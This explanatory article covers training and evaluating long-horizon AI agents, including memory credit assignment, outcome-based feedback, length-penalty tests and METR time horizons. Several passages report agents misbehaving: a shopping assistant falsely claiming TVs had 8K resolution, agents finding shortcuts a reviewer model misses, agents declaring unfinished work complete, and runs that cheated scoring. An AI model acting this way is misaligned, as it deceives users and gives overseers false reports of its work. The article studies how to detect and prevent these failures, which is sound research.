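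The Seq-RL agent also checked its work more. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, it spent 2.7 turns per task running tests, compared with about 1.1 for both the untrained model and the agent trained on isolated tasks. This difference is an effect of training, and it is the most direct evidence that isolated episodes teach agents less about persistent work. But the Seq-RL agent both gets credit for later tasks and practises in long sessions, and either could explain the result. Training an agent in long sessions with a separate grade for each task would show which matters more.

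For memory files, the trainer has to work out which note helped or hurt. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to keep notes on conversations of up to 32 sessions, then graded it on questions about those conversations. As with persistent files, GRPO's usual comparison between runs is unfair here, because runs that kept different notes in session 3 start session 4 from different memories.

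Their method uses two rewards for session $t$:

$$r_t^{\text{global}} = R(M_T, Q_t), \qquad r_t^{\text{local}} = R(M_t, Q_t).$$

Here $Q_t$ is the set of questions whose answers depend on session $t$, $M_t$ is the memory right after that session, and $M_T$ is the memory at the end. $R$ measures how well another model answers the questions from that memory, minus a penalty for an oversized memory. For the local reward, the trainer picks some sessions at random, restores the memory from just before each one, and runs that session several times. All runs of a given session start from the same memory, so their scores are comparable.

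With both rewards, the answers scored 49.7 on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 46.6 for standard GRPO. The share of required evidence missing from memory fell from 10.2% to 6.7%. These gains come from training, though the extra samples from the reruns may explain part of them. Gradually increasing the number of sessions from 8 to 32 had a much larger effect. Without this curriculum, the score was 24.1.

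The formulas can still penalize the wrong session. Suppose the agent correctly records a user's new address in session 3 and deletes it in session 20. Questions about the address belong to session 3, so the global reward penalizes that session's notes. It penalizes session 20 only if one of that session's own questions also needs the address. The local reward shows that the original note was good, but it doesn't penalize the deletion either. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) attributes results to individual memory writes instead of whole sessions.

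This approach also needs labels that connect each question to a session. A code library has roughly equivalent labels if each test belongs to a module, but one failing test can involve edits from several sessions. Running the later sessions takes more resources than labeling. To compare eight versions of one edit over the next five sessions, the trainer needs 48 episodes instead of eight.

### Grading on a predicted outcome

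If waiting takes too long, the trainer can grade the work now on what will probably happen later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared this with immediate feedback. They trained shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated customer, who either rated the conversation immediately or first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. Then 200 people tried the assistants:

| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Utility | Regret rate |
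|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Utility is −1 if the customer buys a product that doesn't meet their requirement, 0 if they buy nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The two assistants looked equally good until the customers learned what they had bought. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution.

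The training signal caused the difference, since everything else about the training was the same. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by making the customer too optimistic. But whether a television has 8K resolution is already settled when the customer buys it, which makes it much easier to predict than whether a patch will cause trouble in six months.

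In the shortcut example, even a weak forecast would at first be enough to favor careful work. Suppose a reviewer model flags patches it considers likely to cause trouble, and each flag subtracts one point from the reward. Careful work then scores higher on average if the reviewer's flag rate for shortcuts exceeds its rate for careful patches by more than five percentage points. But training also rewards the agent for finding shortcuts that the reviewer misses, so this advantage can disappear. MONA depends on its overseer's forecasts in the same way. A developer can guard against unreliable forecasts by holding back some real delayed results and regularly checking the forecasts against them.

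A milder version compares only the runs that passed. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) uses a grader that reads several passing solutions to the same task, looks for unnecessary changes and potential problems, and gives better solutions more of the credit. Compared with training on pass/fail grades alone, this raised pass rates later in training on one of two benchmarks and shortened runs on both. These training effects concern the current task and don't show that the code was easier to maintain.

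### Training without episodes

The most thorough change is to drop the end of the episode and train the agent on its average reward per step over an unlimited time:

$$\rho(\pi) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\right].$$

A critic then estimates how much better or worse than this average the agent will do from each state. After a step with reward $r_t$, which takes the agent from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, the advantage is

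$$\delta_t = r_t - \rho + v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t).$$

Suppose each session counts as one step and an agent that always works carefully averages 0.90. After one shortcut, each of the next five sessions scores 0.20 lower, so the damaged code's value is 1.00 lower than clean code's. The shortcut's advantage is $0.95 - 0.90 - 1.00 = -0.95$, which matches the difference between the six-session totals of 4.45 with the shortcut and 5.40 without it. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance how many sessions to count, because the critic learns how long the damage lasts.

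However, the long-run average doesn't reflect a one-time loss, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, if the business later recovers. The usual methods also assume that the agent can recover from whatever state it reaches, which isn't true if the company goes bankrupt. GRPO has no critic to estimate the value function $v$, and learning accurate values for an entire codebase would be difficult.

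Reset-free training lets the agent continue from whatever state it left behind. It is common in robotics, where someone would otherwise have to put the objects back after every attempt. The agent gets practice with the messy states it will meet in use, but one bad change can spoil all the data that follows. Removing the resets doesn't make the reward cover later results, so the trainer still has to credit those results to the earlier work.

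If reward is counted without an end, an agent can also keep earning reward indefinitely from influence it gains over its users. For a software agent, a safer compromise is a trial of three to six sessions that starts from a clean copy of the code. This is long enough to reveal most of the damage in the examples above, and resetting the code between trials limits how much noise accumulates and how far ahead the agent has a reason to plan.

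## Testing an agent for a length penalty

Agents fail long tasks more often than short ones even when training does not penalize length, because errors compound ($p = q^H$). A success rate that falls with length is therefore not evidence of a penalty. To detect a penalty, a developer has to compare the agent before and after training and check whether long tasks improved less than compounding errors would predict.

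### The success rate that compounding errors predict

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple version of that prediction. Suppose the agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, given that it hasn't failed yet. Survival analysis calls this a constant hazard rate. Ord counts the minutes that a person would need for the work, since agents are usually faster. The chance of success on a task of length $t$ is then

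$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the agent's half-life. With a half-life of one hour, the agent completes half of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes. Doubling the length squares the success rate. For 99% reliability, the task can last only about 52 seconds.

Ord fitted this curve to the success rates of six agents measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has two parameters instead of one, though Ord made no formal statistical comparison. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 50% of 59-minute tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. With a constant hazard, the predicted task length for 80% success is 19 minutes.

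Other data fit less well. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% length. A constant hazard predicts about three times. The people METR tested departed much further from the curve. They succeeded about half of the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give 0.4%. (Ord's article gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

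In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The replacement is a Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}},$$

where a $\kappa$ below 1 means that the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Estimates of $\kappa$ cluster around 0.6 for agents and are about 0.37 for people. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation without any hazard. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, as if the agent and the task were opponents in a game. In the simplest case, the agent wins with probability $h/(h+t)$.

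With a 50% success rate at one hour, the three curves give these success rates:

| Task length | Constant hazard (%) | Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ (%) | Difficulty rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99 | 94 | 98 |
| 15 minutes | 84 | 74 | 80 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 hours | 25 | 35 | 33 |
| 8 hours | 0.4 | 9 | 11 |

An agent that completes 9% of eight-hour tasks does surprisingly well compared with the first curve, but about as expected compared with the other two. A developer who tests only the finished agent could therefore find or miss a length penalty depending on which curve they choose.

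The Weibull fit could also reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks rather than agents becoming less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have one of four hours, with a constant hazard in each. The agent then completes 45% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, it would complete 20% of two-hour tasks (45% squared), but it completes 36%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier kind of task. The hazard seems to fall although it is constant in every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version. However precisely it is measured, a Weibull or log-logistic curve of success against task length (METR's is log-logistic) can't rule out a hazard that rises during each task.

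### Making tasks that differ only in length

The test needs long and short tasks of matched difficulty. For a software agent, the developer could ask for the same kind of edit in 2, 8 or 32 files. If the same two files appear in every version and have their own tests, the developer can also compare success on those two files alone. They need the same edits in every version, so the compounding chance of error over more edits can't explain a difference in success on them.

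Zhao ran this kind of comparison on chains of simple arithmetic, where each step used the previous result and two numbers from lists in the prompt. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to a 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when they were the first half of the 48-step chain. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in a 96-step chain than in a 48-step chain.

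Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists, even though they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the correct halfway result and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of short tasks. These are arithmetic problems with no tools, so the size of the effect may be very different for agents. But they show that a model can do worse on identical steps inside a longer task, so an agent can fall below a compounding curve fitted to short tasks before reinforcement learning begins. Zhao didn't test whether training caused the effect.

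To isolate the effect of training, the developer runs the paired tasks on checkpoints from just before and after reinforcement learning. Suppose success on the two shared files is 5 points lower in the 32-file version than in the shorter one before training, and 20 points lower afterward. Training has then made the agent worse at the same work in the longer task relative to the shorter one.

The tools, prompts and limits have to stay the same for both checkpoints. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that the same model completes longer tasks with better surrounding software, so a software upgrade between the two tests could hide a penalty or create the appearance of one.

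### Two agents with the same improvement on short tasks

The paired test covers only the shared part of the work. For complete tasks, the developer needs a baseline for how much success should rise at each length. Suppose training multiplies the risk of failure at every point in a task by the same factor $r$. Then

$$S_{\text{after}}(t) = S_{\text{before}}(t)^{\,r}, \qquad r = \frac{\ln S_{\text{after}}(t_0)}{\ln S_{\text{before}}(t_0)},$$

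where $t_0$ is a short reference length. This holds whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling, so the developer doesn't have to choose between Ord's two curves.

Take an agent with a half-life of one hour. Training raises its success on 15-minute tasks from 84% to 92%, which means that the risk has halved ($r = 0.5$). The table shows the baseline and two invented outcomes, with all figures in percent:

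| Task length | Before training | Baseline after training | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 71 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 hours | 25 | 50 | 51 | 26 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 25 | 24 | 6 |

Agent A still fails three-quarters of the four-hour tasks, but it has no length penalty from training, because its success rate at every task length improved as much as the baseline predicts. Agent B improved only on the shorter tasks. Its success rate on 15-minute tasks corresponds to a half-life of two hours, but its success rates on two-hour and four-hour tasks still correspond to a half-life of about one hour.

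Percentage points alone can be misleading. Halving the risk would raise success on eight-hour tasks from 0.4% to about 6%, a smaller gain in points than on 15-minute tasks. Fair training can therefore produce only a small percentage-point gain on the longest tasks.

Estimating the baseline precisely takes many attempts. With 100 independent attempts at 15-minute tasks before training and 100 after, the one-standard-error range for the two-hour prediction would be 37% to 67%, even if the starting 25% were exact. With 1,000 attempts each time, the range narrows to about 46–55%. One-hour tasks give a more precise estimate of $r$ for the same number of attempts, but agent B has already fallen behind at that length, so using it as the reference would lower the two-hour baseline to 36% and hide much of the penalty.

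Averaging over tasks before applying the formula can also create a false penalty. Suppose the agent always passes five long tasks and never passes another five, for an average of 50%. With $r = 0.5$, the formula predicts 71% from the average. But when applied to each task separately, it predicts no change, since 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. Calculating a prediction for each task and then averaging the predictions is better, but it takes many runs per task.

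A shortfall like agent B's could come from training tasks that were too short, a limit that was too low or long runs that were underweighted. To find out which, the developer can train another agent from the same checkpoint with the same tasks and compute, changing only the suspected fault. Both versions need several training runs, since one unlucky run can look like a length penalty.

### How the long runs end

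Recording how each attempt ended can narrow down the cause before anyone retrains the agent. Suppose agent B made 100 attempts at two-hour tasks before training and 100 after:

| Ending | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work submitted | 25 | 26 |
| Unfinished work submitted as complete | 10 | 50 |
| Stopped by the turn or token limit | 30 | 5 |
| Finished, but wrong | 35 | 19 |

The success rate barely moved, but the agent now submits half of its attempts unfinished. Fewer attempts stopped by the limit would normally look like progress. Chen and colleagues list declaring a half-finished job done as a typical failure of agents on long tasks. So to tell whether training made it more common, the developer needs the same counts for short tasks and for the untrained checkpoint. A separate count of attempts in which the agent had a working solution and then broke it would reveal over-persistence.

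This test should use a different grader from the one used in training. Chen and colleagues warn that the progress measures used in training and testing can share mistaken assumptions. If the training reward counted a confident final report as progress, a test that does the same would miss false claims in those reports.

The developer should then give both checkpoints a larger budget of turns and tokens. If the trained agent's long-task success rises toward the baseline, the original limit caused at least part of the shortfall. In the example above, the limit stopped only five attempts after training, so a larger budget can help few attempts unless it also changes when the agent stops. That agent's shortfall more likely came from a reward that favored early submission.

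### Repeated success on the same task

An average success rate can hide whether the agent is reliable on some long tasks or lucky on all of them. The measure pass^k gives the chance that $k$ separate attempts at a task all succeed. If $c$ of $n$ attempts passed, the usual unbiased estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With six passes in eight attempts, pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

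An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half of the time, pass^8 over all these tasks would be about 33%, compared with 0.4% if it had a 50% chance on every task. In group-relative training, only the mixed third would provide a regular signal.

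Longer tasks have a lower pass^k even without a training penalty. Under a constant hazard, passing a one-hour task four times in a row is as likely as passing a four-hour task once, so the task length at which pass^4 is 50% is a quarter of the length at which a single attempt has a 50% chance of passing. This remains true if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, provided the mix of tasks is the same at every length. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the length for four successes was shorter by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, rather than four.

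The smaller gap means that attempts at the same task have the same outcome more often than a constant hazard predicts. In Zhao's model, this implies a failure risk that grows faster than task length, the opposite of what the Weibull fits suggested. Zhao's analysis found no clear sign of a falling risk in METR's data and some evidence of a rising one for several of the most capable models. These results can be read as a change in risk within a task only if the start of a long task is as easy as the same work on its own, which was false in the arithmetic experiments.

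In a test of training, pass^k is most useful when measured before and after training at each task length. If the average success rate on long tasks rises but pass^4 doesn't, the agent has gained occasional successes but hasn't become more reliable.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements are the best-known evidence about long tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. An agent makes six attempts at each task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and METR checks for attempts that cheated the scoring and for budgets that were too small. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to the results predicts a 50% success rate. This length is the time a person takes to do the task, not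 the time the agent can work unattended.

This horizon has grown quickly. It was about an hour for the best model in March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 207 days. A year later, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. METR's update that month added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

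The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Very long tasks were also scarce before the November update. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January took eight hours or more. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

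Equal proportional increases in human task time don't always mean equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

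Growth from about one hour to about 12, or even to the 5.3 hours at the low end of that interval, rules out a fixed barrier to long tasks at the lengths where agents used to fail. It doesn't show that long tasks received as much training signal as short ones. If the risk of failure per minute stays constant throughout a task, halving that risk doubles the time horizon at every success rate. A developer could, in principle, halve it by training only on one-hour tasks, as long as the improvement carried over to longer ones. The models in the trend may also differ in size, data and tools, as well as in reinforcement learning.

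Outsiders can't easily separate these causes, because leading companies publish little about their training. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to withhold information that could help other developers advance faster.

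### Benchmarks that trace where long runs fail

HORIZON, the benchmark in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), comes closer to the matched test because it lengthens tasks in a controlled way. The study collected about 3,100 runs and sorted the failures by cause. It treats an agent's breaking point as a range of lengths over which success drops sharply and failures shift from local, repairable errors to ones the agent can't recover from. That range depends on both the model and the kind of task, so one maximum length for all agents would be meaningless.

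Compounding errors alone could cause a sharp drop in success. The change in failure types is more informative, since it suggests that errors late in a long run are harder to undo. HORIZON tests finished models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning changed the task length at which their success drops sharply, but running it on checkpoints from before and after training would.

*UltraHorizon* (2025) tests agents on long exploration tasks where they can see only part of the environment. The agents tended to get stuck in their early assumptions, and people did markedly better. A wrong early assumption can ruin every later step, which breaks the independence that the formula $q^H$ assumes. A test that records when each failed run first went wrong would reveal such errors.

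Ordinary agent benchmarks contain few long runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected 2,518 runs from three of them. The runs averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench, 33 on TerminalBench and 10 on the biology benchmark BixBench, though some reached 200. An agent could therefore have a severe length penalty at 200 steps and still get a good average score on all three.

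### Tasks without a checkable ending

A program can score METR's time-horizon tasks, which also makes such tasks suitable for pass/fail training. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that agents struggled in messier settings without clear feedback, so METR's November update added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

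We would expect this if training mainly rewards results that a program can check soon after the work ends. Epoch AI likewise cautions that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities may not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to verify. However, judgment tasks may also be harder to learn for other reasons, and neither comparison holds difficulty constant.

Agents also seem to do worse on real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of tasks that agents complete with 80% success. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times longer than what OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's figure. Naam derived the benchmark estimates from a general capability index instead of direct METR measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways besides how easy they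 are to check. To find out whether grading causes the gap, a developer would have to match checkable and hard-to-check tasks for difficulty and length, then test the agent on both before and after training.
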